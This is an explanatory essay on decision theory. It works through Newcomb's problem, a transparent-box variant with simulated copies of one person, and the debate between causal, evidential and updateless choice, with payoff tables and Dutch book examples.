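# Simulated and real copies of one agent: conflict and cooperation after they observe different things

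## Predictors, copies and ways of choosing

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among the acts open to it. Some of its best-known problems involve a predictor, a being or machine that forecasts what a person will choose and sets the payoffs accordingly. One way to make the forecast is to simulate the person in the situation and see what the simulation does. There are then at least two copies of the person, one simulated and one real, with the same memories and way of thinking. But the predictor can show the simulated copy something the real copy never sees, and from then on the two may want different things.

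### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard problem about predictors, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a person faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The person knows all of this.

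| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best expected effects. Let q be the probability that the million is already in the box. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. The person's choice cannot change q, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes whatever the value of q.

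Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected outcome given that it performs that act, counting what the act indicates as well as what it causes. One-boxing is strong evidence that the opaque box contains the million. With a flawless predictor, one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000, so a follower of EDT takes only the opaque box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work out the case of a predictor that is right 75% of the time. One-boxing then has an expected value of $750,000. Two-boxing yields $1,001,000 a quarter of the time and $1,000 otherwise, which averages $251,000. With these prizes, EDT favours one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

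EDT scores an act A by summing P(S | A) × U(A, S) over the possible states of the world S, where P(S | A) is the probability of S given that one does A, and U is the utility of the outcome. CDT, in David Lewis's 1981 version, sums P(K) × U(A, K) over hypotheses K about how the things one cares about depend causally on what one does. The probability of each K stays the same whichever act one is considering.

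In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) illustrates the case for taking both boxes by imagining that the opaque box has no back, so a friend standing behind it can see what it holds. Whether she sees a million dollars or nothing, she knows that the person choosing would leave $1,000 richer by taking both. One-boxers point out that everyone who took only the opaque box left with $1 million, while everyone who took both left with $1,000. Causal theorists reply that the predictor is paying people to be irrational, much as it might pay them to believe that the sky is green. Gary Drescher, in the 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, compares this reply to the complaint of a student whose examiner gives points only for wrong answers. Drescher finds the reply suspect because the person choosing, unlike the student, knows about the rigging and can take it into account.

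EDT also has an awkward case. Yudkowsky describes a gene that makes its carriers prone to fatal throat abscesses and also makes them like chewing gum. Among carriers, 89% of gum chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among everyone else, the figures are 8% and 11%. Gum therefore protects people whether or not they carry the gene. But most chewers are carriers, so chewing gum is evidence that someone is more likely to die. Someone who decided based on this evidence would avoid gum and lose its protection. Some defenders of EDT reply that an evidential reasoner would chew the gum, but the same defence is generally thought to lead to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

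### Why a predictor may hold a copy

A predictor that is never wrong may have to run something very like the person. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, argues this on the grounds that people can base a choice on anything that comes to mind. In his example, someone facing the boxes thinks of a summer camp, a counsellor called Andrew and a candy bar. The names have 27 letters in total, 27 is an odd number, and taking only one box would be an odd thing to do, so the person takes one box. To predict this choice, the predictor has to reproduce the memories, the whim and the counting. A predictor that can do this for every whim can also predict everything else about the person, and Aaronson proposes counting it as running another instance of that person.

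Choosing at random does not help the person beat the predictor either. Suppose the person takes one box with probability p, and the predictor, knowing p, fills the box with the same probability. Aaronson shows that the expected payoff is then $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which is highest when p is 1.

Several readers of Aaronson's post doubted that prediction requires so much. One objected that the predictor only has to forecast which boxes the person takes, which may involve a small part of the brain. The same reader added that if Aaronson's argument for one-boxing became famous, the predictor could check whether a person knew and accepted it. Another pointed out that people have limited computing power and cannot base a decision on just any aspect of their experience. These objections are fair if the predictor is usually right, but Aaronson's argument is strongest when the predictor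 is always right, even about people who choose in peculiar ways.

A predictor can also work without a copy, and Cooper and colleagues mention one that reads a person's DNA at birth. They also show that you can't tell how a predictor works from its accuracy alone. A predictor that is right 75% of the time might toss a coin. On tails it simulates the person and acts on the result, and on heads it fills the box or leaves it empty at random. A one-boxer then finds the million three times in four and a two-boxer one time in four. The odds would be the same if the predictor simulated nobody and relied on some sign that is right 75% of the time. The method still matters, because only a simulation contains someone who sees something and makes a choice. If the predictor uses one, the person now looking at the boxes might be the simulated one.

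In the standard problem, the simulated copy and the real copy both see a closed box. Drescher's predictor takes a detailed snapshot of the world and runs it forward faster than real time. Drescher notes that the closed box keeps the person from learning the forecast. If the person could look inside, the simulation would have to include its own result before it had finished. When both boxes are transparent, the predictor avoids this problem by running the simulation on the assumption that the person sees a million dollars. The simulated copy then sees a full box, whatever the real copy later sees.

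### Before and after an observation

Yudkowsky supposes that people facing Newcomb's problem could first make resolutions that later carry themselves out with no chance to reconsider. If someone resolves to one-box before the predictor examines them, the resolution causes the predictor to fill the box, so even a follower of CDT has reason to make it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal theorist can accept that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box and still hold that the act itself is irrational. The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on Aaronson's post, called the problem a standard case of time-inconsistency, in which the best plan made beforehand is no longer the best act when the time comes.

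Decision theorists therefore distinguish the agent's standpoint before observation, when no copy has seen anything distinctive, from the standpoint after observation of a copy that has. Economists call these "ex ante" and "interim". For a follower of CDT, it also matters how early the first standpoint is. Cooper and colleagues point out that if the predictor works from DNA taken at birth, any resolution the person makes comes too late to influence the forecast, so CDT still favours two-boxing. They instead judge plans by an evidential standard, under which one-boxing is the best plan whether or not the resolution can influence the forecast.

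An example without a predictor makes the remaining terms easier to grasp. One night a machine copies a woman called Ana. One copy will wake in a red room and the other in a blue room. Pressing a button in the red room takes $10 from the copy there and pays $100 to the copy in the blue room. Ana knows all this when she goes to sleep.

A policy is a rule that specifies what to do for each thing the agent might see. "Press the button on seeing red walls, do nothing on seeing blue ones" is a policy. Before she sees any walls, the policy looks good to Ana, since one copy loses $10 and the other gains $100, an average gain of $45. After seeing the walls, the copy in the red room knows that pressing will cost her $10 and bring her nothing.

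An updateless choice follows the policy that was best before the agent observed anything, even if the agent has since seen something that means following it will put the agent at a disadvantage. The copy in the red room chooses this way if she presses the button because pressing was part of the best plan the night before. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best agent as the one whose policy is best according to its prior beliefs, which are those it held before observing anything.

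Despite its name, an updateless agent still responds to evidence. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which first stated the theory, treats the agent as a program that takes its memories and sensations as input and returns an output. The program considers every place where it runs on that input and picks the output with the best expected results overall. It ignores a possible world only if its output makes no difference there, not merely because that world conflicts with what it sees. In Dai's example, the program must state the probability of red before each draw from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls. After one red ball has been removed, the answer that scores best on average is four ninths, which is also what ordinary updating gives.

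A self-locating belief is a belief about which copy one is, rather than about what the world is like. When Ana's copies wake, before they open their eyes, each knows that there are two rooms, two copies and one button, but may still give even odds to being in the red room. When each copy opens her eyes, she learns which room she is in but nothing new about how the rooms are arranged.

An agent has a selfish preference, also called an indexical preference, if it cares only about what happens to the copy it is. The copy in the red room has such a preference if she cares about her own $10 but not about the other copy's $100. This preference makes the button a problem, because if she cared about both copies equally, she would press it at once without considering what she had planned the night before.

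### How the question arose

Nozick's 1969 paper described a conflict between two accepted principles, choosing the act that is better whatever the state of the world and choosing the act with the highest expected utility. Allan Gibbard and William Harper distinguished CDT from EDT in print in 1978, building on a proposal Robert Stalnaker had made in a 1972 letter to Lewis. Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) defended the reality of choice in a deterministic physical world, and the 2009 talk drew on the same ideas. Much of the later discussion took place on LessWrong, an online forum. The *Timeline of decision theory* dates Vladimir Nesov's post *Counterfactual Mugging* to 19 March 2009 and Dai's post to 13 August. Nesov described a predictor that asks the loser of a coin toss for money, and that would have given the same person a prize if the coin had landed the other way, but only if it predicted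 that they would pay after losing. In 2022 the computer scientist Paul Christiano argued that the apparent differences between evidential and updateless choice are better explained as differences in what agents want. On this account, an observation can change a person's preferences, and simulated and real copies of one person can end up in conflict.

How bad that conflict is depends partly on what the copies can do for each other. With Ana's button, only one copy can help the other, and she loses money by doing so. Suppose the blue room also had a button, which took $10 from the copy there and gave $100 to the copy in the red room. If both copies pressed, each would come out $90 ahead. But each would still save $10 by not pressing her own button, and neither can speak to the other or hold her to a promise. Can copies that now want different things still reach deals that leave each of them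 better off?

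## The conflict in one example: three copies and two boxes

Christiano's 2022 post describes a case in which one copy could make another much richer at a small cost to herself, but has no selfish reason to. It is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The small box always holds $1,000, the big box holds either $10,000 or nothing, and a person may take one box or both. A very accurate predictor has put the $10,000 in the big box only if it forecast that the person would leave the small box alone whether they saw the big one full or empty.

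Suppose the person is Ana. To make its forecast, the predictor runs two detailed simulations of her. One simulated copy sees an empty big box, and the other sees a full one. The predictor fills the real big box if both simulated copies leave the small box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The real copy then arrives, sees whether the big box is full, and makes her own choice. All three copies know the rules, but none can tell whether she is simulated.

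### Four policies and what they pay

Ana loses nothing by taking whatever is in the big box, so her only decision is whether to take the small one. Each policy name below gives her choice when the big box is empty, then her choice when it is full. For example, "take/leave" means taking the small box if the big one is empty and leaving it if the big one is full.

| Policy (empty/full) | What the real copy sees | What the real copy gets |
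|---|---|---|
| leave/leave | full box | $10,000 |
| take/leave | empty box | $1,000 |
| take/take | empty box | $1,000 |
| leave/take | empty box | $0 |

Nobody gets $11,000, because the predictor fills the big box only for someone who would leave the small one. Before the agent observes anything, leave/leave is the best policy, $9,000 better than the next best.

This result depends on the predictor testing Ana with both an empty and a full big box, and other versions of the problem use different tests. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), the predictor fills the big box if it predicts that the person would leave the small box after seeing that the big one is full. Abram Demski's *CDT=EDT=UDT* has a similar rule, with only a full box in the simulation. A predictor could also simulate only an empty box, as in one of the arrangements in *Thoughts on the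 transparent Newcomb's problem*. With Christiano's prizes, the real copy would get the following:

| Policy (empty/full) | Predictor tests both boxes | Tests only a full box | Tests only an empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave/leave | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| take/leave | $1,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| take/take | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| leave/take | $0 | $0 | $11,000 |

If the predictor tests only a full box, Ana can plan to take the small box whenever the big one is empty and still get her $10,000. If it tests an empty box, whether or not it also tests a full one, a copy that sees an empty big box must turn down $1,000 for the real copy to get the larger prize.

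Testing the agent with the big box both full and empty also avoids a logical problem. Suppose the predictor only forecast what the real copy would do, and filled the big box if it predicted she would leave the small one. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* calls someone with the policy leave/take a rebel. She leaves the small box if the big one is empty and takes it if the big one is full, so either forecast would be wrong. Christiano's predictor instead tests what she would do in each case. The rebel fails the test with the full box, so she finds the big box empty, leaves the small one and gets nothing.

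### A selfish copy who sees an empty box

Three assumptions simplify the calculations. Money in a simulation is worthless because the simulated copy never gets to spend it. Prediction is perfect, so each simulated copy does exactly what the real copy would do on seeing the same box. All copies get equal weight, so if two copies see the same thing, each assigns a 50% chance to being the real one.

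Which copies see which box depends on Ana's policy.

| Policy | Copies who see an empty box | Copies who see a full box |
|---|---|---|
| leave/leave | one simulated | one simulated, one real |
| any other | one simulated, one real | one simulated |

Now suppose each copy cares only about her own money. If the copy at the empty box takes the small box, Ana's policy is take/leave or take/take. Either way the real big box is empty, so the real copy sees an empty box too. The copy who is choosing has a 50% chance of being the real one, so she expects 0.5 × $1,000 = $500. If she leaves the small box, she gets nothing. Christiano gives the same reason for taking the money.

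Leaving the small box still gives her $500 less than taking it, even though the money she gives up is worthless if she leaves. She is sure that she would leave the small box if the big one were full, so if she also leaves it now, her policy is leave/leave, and the only copy who sees an empty box is simulated. If she takes the small box, her policy is take/leave. A real copy then also sees an empty box, and she has an even chance of being that copy.

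A follower of EDT would reason this way, but a follower of CDT holds her beliefs about Ana's policy fixed while she compares the two acts. If she believes that the policy is one of the three that leave the real box empty, taking gains her $500, as before. If she is certain that the policy is leave/leave, she is certain that she is simulated, and she is indifferent between the two acts.

The tie disappears if she has any doubt about the policy. Suppose she gives even odds to leave/leave and take/leave. Her expected gain from taking the small box then depends on how she counts copies, for which Cooper and colleagues describe two rules, halfing and thirding. Under halfing, she learns nothing about the policy from seeing an empty box, because a simulated copy sees one under either policy. She keeps the even odds and splits the 50% for take/leave equally between the two copies that see an empty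 box under it, so she has a 25% chance of being real and an expected gain of $250. Under thirding, she also gives more weight to take/leave, because more copies see an empty box under it. Her chance of being real is then one in three and her expected gain is about $333, so she takes the small box under either rule.

The predictor's mistakes would also break the tie. Suppose it runs both simulations correctly but makes a mistake one time in a hundred when filling the box. Even under leave/leave, a real copy would occasionally see an empty box. A causal reasoner who saw an empty box would have about a 1% chance of being real and would expect to gain about $10 by taking the small box.

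### A selfish copy who sees a full box

Selfish followers of CDT and EDT choose differently at the full box. Suppose the copy expects everyone to follow leave/leave. Two copies then see a full box, and she has a 50% chance of being the real one. Leaving the small box is worth 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000. A follower of CDT treats the contents of the big box and the choices of the other copies as fixed, so she values taking both boxes at 0.5 × $11,000 = $5,500. She therefore takes the small box too, expecting $500 more than if she left it.

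If she is simulated, her taking the small box causes the predictor to leave the real big box empty, which costs the real copy $10,000. That effect counts under CDT, but a selfish copy gives it no weight because the money would have gone to someone else.

A follower of EDT asks what would be true if she took the small box. The other copy who saw a full big box would also take the small one, since the two think alike and see the same thing. One of the two is simulated and would fail the test, so the predictor would leave the real big box empty. Anyone who sees a full box and takes the small one must therefore be simulated, which makes her winnings worthless. She concludes that she gets nothing of value by taking the small box and $5,000 by leaving it, as long as the copies who see an empty box leave the small box too.

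This answer depends on simulated money being worthless. If a simulated copy could enjoy simulated money as much as the real copy enjoys real money, someone who saw a full box would get $11,000 by taking both boxes and $10,000 by leaving the small one, so taking both would be the better choice under both theories. Occasional errors by the predictor matter much less. If the predictor fills the box wrongly one time in a hundred, leaving the small box is worth about $4,975 to the evidential reasoner. Taking both is worth about $109, which comes from the rare case in which she is real and the predictor filled the box by mistake.

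The evidential reasoner leaves the small box when she sees the full box, but she still does not get the $10,000. Her counterpart at the empty box is just as selfish and takes the small box, so the predictor leaves the real big box empty and the real copy gets $1,000. Selfish causal reasoners also end up with $1,000. They do not reach leave/leave even if the copy at the empty box is indifferent and happens to leave, because the copy at the full box takes the small box.

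Christiano notes that a follower of EDT could have avoided the loss by closing her eyes. If none of the three copies looks, they are all in the same position and make the same choice. Each has a two-in-three chance of being simulated, the figure that *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* gives for a predictor that simulates both boxes. If she is selfish, she expects about $3,333 (a third of $10,000) from leaving the small box and about $333 from taking it. She therefore leaves it, and the real copy gets $10,000.

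Closing her eyes does not help a selfish follower of CDT. She still has a one-in-three chance of being real, and if she is real, taking the small box adds $1,000, so she takes it. The evidential reasoner loses the $10,000 only because she looks. With her eyes shut, she could be any of the three copies, but once she sees an empty box, she knows she will never have the $10,000 herself.

### Copies who care about the real copy's money

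Christiano also considers someone who wants the money to do good with it. If the copy at the empty box thinks this way, she may reason that leaving the small box gives a real person outside the simulation a good chance of getting $10,000. If all three copies care only about how much the real copy gets, whichever of them that is, then they all want the same thing.

We call a policy stable if no copy who expects the others to follow it could do better by switching. EDT and CDT differ about what a switch involves. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2024) explains that an evidential reasoner assumes that if she switches, she also switches all the other times she is in the same situation, while a causal reasoner assumes that she switches only this once. The two tests of stability give the same results when no situation comes up more than once in a single run, as *The Value of Recall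 in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) notes. In Christiano's case they can differ, because the real copy always sees the same thing as one of the simulated copies.

The table gives the change in the real copy's expected money if an unselfish copy switches.

| Policy the copy expects | What she sees | Change if she switches (EDT) | Change if she switches (CDT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave/leave | empty box | −$9,000 | −$10,000 |
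| leave/leave | full box | −$10,000 | −$4,500 |
| take/take | empty box | −$1,000 | −$500 |
| take/take | full box | $0 | $0 |

The EDT figures come from the payoffs of the four policies. For example, if every copy at an empty box switches from leaving to taking, the policy changes from leave/leave to take/leave, and the real copy gets $1,000 instead of $10,000.

The CDT figures are for only one copy switching while the other follows the plan. Under leave/leave, a copy who sees an empty box is certainly simulated. If she takes the small box, the predictor leaves the real big box empty. The real copy then sees an empty box, leaves the small box as planned, and gets nothing instead of $10,000. A copy who sees a full box is equally likely to be simulated or real. Taking the small box costs the real copy $10,000 if she is simulated and gains $1,000 if she is real, for an average loss of $4,500.

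Leave/leave is therefore stable for unselfish copies under either theory. The selfish causal reasoner at the full box expected to gain $500 by taking, but an unselfish one cares about the $10,000 that taking might destroy. Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* proves a general result of this kind: the policy that is best before observation is always stable for causal reasoners who share an aim and count copies by thirding.

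Take/take is also stable, although it leaves the real copy $9,000 worse off. If each copy expects the others to take the small box, neither simulated copy can get the big box filled on her own, because the predictor fills it only if both leave the small box. A copy who sees an empty box might also be the real one, in which case leaving the small box loses her $1,000. Shared aims remove the conflict between the copies, but they still have to coordinate.

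Game theorists know this problem from games in which a single player forgets earlier moves. One approach, which *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* calls the multiselves approach, treats the player as a team whose members each act at a different point on behalf of the whole. Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which a player chooses left or right twice and forgets the first choice before making the second. She gets 2 for going right both times, 1 for going left both times and nothing for a mixture. If she expects to go left at one point, her best move at the other is also left, so going left twice is stable, however large the prize for going right twice.

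In Christiano's case, an unselfish copy who sees an empty box needs only a little confidence in the others to leave the small box. Let b be the probability she gives to the copies at the full box leaving theirs. If she follows EDT, leaving is worth b × $10,000 to the real copy and taking is worth $1,000 whatever the others do, so she leaves if b is above 10%. If she follows CDT and expects the other copy at the empty box to take, leaving gains b × $9,000 if she is simulated and loses $1,000 if she is real. If she thinks she is equally likely to be either, she leaves if b is above one in nine.

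A copy who sees the big box empty also has good reason to be confident that a copy who sees it full will leave the small box. With a perfect predictor, an unselfish copy who sees the full box can never do harm by leaving the small one. If the copies at the empty box take the small box, her choice makes no difference, and if they leave it, her leaving it too gets the big box filled. So she leaves it if she thinks there is any chance that they will. A copy at the empty box who follows this reasoning can safely leave the small box herself. The same reasoning fails in the game from Tewolde and colleagues, where a player who expects to go left at one point does worse by going right at the other.

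The argument is a little weaker if the predictor makes mistakes. Suppose again that it fills the box wrongly one time in a hundred. The real copy then occasionally sees a full box even under take/take, and taking both boxes would get her $11,000 instead of $10,000. An unselfish evidential reasoner at the full box now needs some reason to leave the small box. She leaves it if she thinks there is more than about a 0.1% chance that the copies at the empty box will leave theirs. Unselfish copies can therefore get stuck at take/take only if they are very pessimistic about one another.

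In Christiano's case, neither CDT nor EDT rules out take/take, because the copies who have to coordinate are looking at different boxes. Wei Dai, in a comment on Demski's *CDT=EDT=UDT*, points out that EDT can coordinate copies who see the same thing while CDT cannot, and that neither can coordinate copies who see different things. The same discussion includes an example of EDT's advantage, in which a forgetful driver comes to two turnings that look alike. Turning off at the first is worth 1, turning off at the second is worth nothing, and driving past both is worth 2. A causal reasoner who expects to turn off every time believes she is at the first turning. If she drove on this once, she would turn off at the second and get nothing, so she turns off now and gets 1. An evidential reasoner assumes that if she drives on here she will drive on at the next turning too, so she drives on and gets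 2.

### Why the copies "can't get along"

Christiano says the problem in the selfish case is that the three copies "can't get along". Before observing anything, Ana cares about everyone she might turn out to be. Once a copy sees an empty box, she stops caring about any copy who gets the $10,000, and takes the small box. Christiano holds that her preferences have changed, though another reading is that she has only learned which copy she is. Either way, Ana wanted the best for all three copies, and now they are working against each other.

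This happens only if the copies are very selfish. Suppose each copy values a dollar that goes to another copy at w dollars, where w is 0 for the selfish copies and 1 for the unselfish ones. Take a follower of EDT who sees an empty box and expects the copies at the full box to leave. If she takes the small box, she has an even chance of getting $1,000 herself, and otherwise someone else gets it, so taking it is worth $500 + w × $500 to her. If she leaves it, the real copy gets $10,000, which is worth w × $10,000 to her. She therefore leaves the small box if w is above 1/19, so she cooperates even if she cares about another copy's dollar only 6% as much as her own.

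Followers of CDT need to care somewhat more, because a copy at the full box can gain by departing from leave/leave. If she expects leave/leave, taking the small box gains her $500 on average and costs the real copy $5,000 on average, so she leaves it if w is above 10%. Above that level, leave/leave is stable for followers of CDT, although they may still fail to coordinate on it.

The conflict also depends on the copy at the empty box thinking that she might be real. If she knew she was simulated, the $1,000 would be worthless to her, and even a slight concern for the real copy would make her leave it. Christiano adds that the copies might care about whether they exist or whether they are in a simulation, but argues that this would not change the basic conflict.

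A selfish copy at the empty box gives up an expected $500 by leaving the small box, while an evidential reasoner at the full box stands to gain an expected $5,000 if the first copy leaves it. The copy at the full box would happily give her $500 of that in return. But under leave/leave, the copy at the empty box exists only in a simulation, and the real copy has no way to pay her.

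## The view that each copy should act on what it now knows

A selfish copy at the empty box takes the small box, although the real copy then gets $1,000 instead of $10,000. One view is that she has done nothing wrong, because she can only choose with the beliefs and aims she has at the time. Leaving the small box was part of the best plan because it helped a copy who sees a full box, and she now knows that she is not that copy. If she kept to the plan, she would give up an expected $500 for something she does not care about.

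People normally ought to use what they learn. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) imagines someone who expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but tries both and finds that she prefers hummus. She should then choose hummus. Abram Demski replied that the best policy beforehand was to choose whichever sandwich she turned out to prefer, so an updateless agent would choose hummus too. Everyday cases like this therefore don't favour either acting on present beliefs or following the best policy. The two recommend different choices only when something depends on what a person would do in a situation she may never face, as when a predictor has tested her.

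### Average success and the case at hand

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), defends taking both boxes even when both are transparent. He argues against functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An agent who follows FDT asks what would happen if her decision procedure produced one act or another everywhere it runs, including inside a predictor. In the cases below, FDT and updateless choice recommend the same acts.

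Schwarz uses the same prizes as the standard Newcomb problem. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and each person does the same thing whatever she sees.

| | If the large box is full | If it is empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Takes only the large box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares judge the two ways of choosing by the last column, while Schwarz judges them by the first two. People who take one box have a higher average because the predictor usually gives them a full box, but someone who can already see the boxes gains $1,000 by taking both. Schwarz holds that the right choice in a situation generally doesn't depend on how the situation came about. He prefers to compare theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose. He admits that he cannot prove his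 test is better.

Schwarz makes the same point with a lower-stakes example of blackmail. A woman can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and nobody will ever threaten her again. Under FDT, she should refuse, because a very reliable blackmailer seldom threatens people who would refuse. Schwarz replies that she already faces the threat and can no longer avoid it.

One reader objected that if the predictor is perfect, nobody who takes both boxes sees the million, so the $1,001,000 payoff is impossible. Schwarz answered that his predictor sometimes makes mistakes. He could also have replied that even with a perfect predictor, someone who takes both boxes will find the large one empty, and $1,000 is still better than nothing. Ana's copy at the empty box is in much the same position.

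Schwarz concedes that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime if they followed FDT, and that an engineer designing an agent should take this into account. But the best design depends on the agent's environment, since someone might reward followers of CDT and punish followers of FDT. Schwarz would build an agent that follows CDT and cares about other people. He thinks this agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, though he adds that the problem practically never arises. If the predictor runs copies of the agent, however, concern for others makes a difference in Newcomb's problem too, as it did for Ana's copies.

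### A box with a bomb in it

MacAskill gives an example against sticking to a plan. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, long dead, simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only if it forecast that she would take the right one. It erred once in a trillion trillion times. It left a note saying it had forecast that she would take the right box.

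Under FDT, she should take the left box. Before she sees anything, a plan to take the left box even if it holds a bomb gives her a one in a trillion trillion chance of dying, while a plan to take the right box if she sees a bomb will almost certainly cost her $100. The left-box plan is better unless she values her life at more than $100 trillion trillion. But once she has seen the bomb, following that plan means burning to death to save $100. Under CDT and EDT, she should take the right box and pay the $100. MacAskill proposes a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: someone who is certain of her situation and of the outcome of each act should choose the act with the best outcome for her.

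*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) replies that people who would take the left box almost never find a bomb in it. It quotes a comparison of the objection to mocking the passengers of a crashed plane for having boarded it. Demski likewise compares the objection to a gambler's complaint, after losing a bet at excellent odds, that the bet was irrational. These comparisons show that making the plan was reasonable, but they do less to justify carrying it out, because the passengers and the gambler chose before they knew the result. If a passenger finds a parachute on a falling plane, the fact that boarding was a good risk is no reason to leave it unused.

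In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes a case in which everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor that is right 99.9% of the time wakes you only if it forecasts that you will cut off your own leg thirty years later, for no benefit. Because the predictor is so rarely wrong, nearly everyone who wakes has to cut off a leg, so a defender of the plan cannot reply that the bad outcome is rare. But the defender can say that those people got thirty years of life for the leg, whereas the person who burns gets nothing.

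In a comment on MacAskill's post, Wei Dai pointed out that the bomb case doesn't specify what the simulated copy saw. If she saw no bomb, she would have taken the left box for free, so the real bomb must be there because of an error, and even an updateless agent would take the right box. The two views disagree only if the simulated copy also saw a bomb. Then an agent who sees a bomb cannot tell whether she is simulated. If she is selfish, she still takes the right box, because her choice saves her life if she is real and makes no difference to her if she is simulated. Another reader noted that the agent would have wanted to bind herself to the left box before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but was not sure how to answer an agent who had not bound herself, unless such selfish aims are somehow wrong.

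Guaranteed Payoffs does not apply to a person who might be simulated, because she is uncertain about her situation. Ana's copy at the empty box is in this position, since she gives herself only a 50% chance of being real. To defend her choice, one has to extend the principle from certainties to probabilities and hold that she should do whatever is best given her present beliefs.

Anthony DiGiovanni, who also favours acting on present beliefs, argues in *How to Not Do Decision Theory Backwards* (2026) that a strong feeling about what to do in a case can help us find reasons but is not itself a reason. On his view, then, revulsion at the bomb case cannot settle the matter either. He also argues that we cannot choose a theory by asking which one performs best, because each theory has a different standard of good performance. If he is right, the argument for taking the right box has to rest on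 the thought behind the revulsion, that nothing the person does now can get her any benefit from the plan.

### A loss foreseen on Sunday

Another objection is that someone who acts on present beliefs can fall for a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss even though the person finds each one favourable when it is offered. *In Defense of Anthropically Updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) discusses an example from the philosopher Briggs.

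On Sunday, experimenters toss a fair coin and put a woman called Beauty to sleep. If the coin lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she has no memory of Monday. They offer her one bet before she sleeps and another each time she wakes. The bets pay as follows, with the sums rounded.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +$17 | −$14 |
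| Bet on waking | −$19 | +$6 on each of two days |
| Total if she takes every bet | −$2 | −$2 |

Sunday's bet is worth $1.50 on average, so she takes it. Suppose she follows EDT and assigns probabilities by thirding. When she wakes, she gives tails a probability of two thirds, because tails leads to two wakings and heads to only one. She also reasons that if she accepts the new bet now, she accepts it on the other day too, so tails would bring her $12. The new bet then seems to be worth (1/3 × −$19) + (2/3 × $12), or about $1.67. She accepts, and loses $2 across all her bets whether the coin landed heads or tails. She has counted the second waking twice, once in the probability of tails and once in the winnings.

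DiGiovanni replies that this is no reason for her to refuse the second bet when she wakes. If she can commit herself on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet, and nobody can exploit her. If she cannot, her only choice on waking is whether to take the second bet. Refusing it would not undo the first, and the second is a good bet given what she now believes. She could see on Sunday that the two bets together would lose her money, but she is no longer choosing between pairs of bets.

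Even on Sunday, she is right to take the first bet if she knows that she will accept the second. Without the first bet, she would lose $3.50 on average, and with it she loses only $2. But she would pay up to $3.50 on Sunday to have the experimenters withdraw the second bet.

DiGiovanni considers two objections. The first is that a person who would commit herself to ignoring a belief does not really hold it. He answers that EDT tells her to choose the best act available to her, and that a commitment removes some of those acts without changing what she believes. The second is that choices simply ought to be best from the agent's standpoint before observation. DiGiovanni cannot refute someone who takes this as a basic principle, but he sees no motivation for it in an agent who has already made the observation. He adds that the Dutch book argument was supposed to give such an agent a reason to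 return to the earlier standpoint, and that it achieves little if it has to assume the principle.

The example also works against only one combination of views. If Beauty followed EDT but counted by halfing, the second bet would seem to be worth −$3.50, and if she followed CDT and counted by thirding, about −$2.33, so she would refuse it in both cases. Other bets work against other combinations. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) discusses a Dutch book by Hitchcock that, as Briggs noted, works only against someone who follows CDT and counts by halfing. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructs one that works against followers of EDT whichever way they count. It requires Beauty's choice to be evidence of what she would do when her information is different but symmetrical.

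Beauty could avoid Briggs's bets by choosing a way of counting that suits her decision theory. DiGiovanni thinks this would be a strange way to form beliefs, since her views about how to choose should not affect how likely she thinks it is that the coin landed tails. But the view that she should act on her present beliefs does not require thirding, so the loss in this example is a problem only for the version of the view that includes it.

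### Paying not to look

Ana's loss is harder to avoid, because selfish copies lose the $10,000 under both CDT and EDT. Anyone who thinks she should act on her present beliefs therefore has to accept some odd behaviour. Before looking, a selfish follower of EDT would agree to give up as much as $9,000 of the real copy's winnings for a blindfold, because she does better if she doesn't look. A blindfold wouldn't help a selfish follower of CDT, but she would pay just as much to bind herself to leave/leave if she could do so before the predictor ran its simulations.

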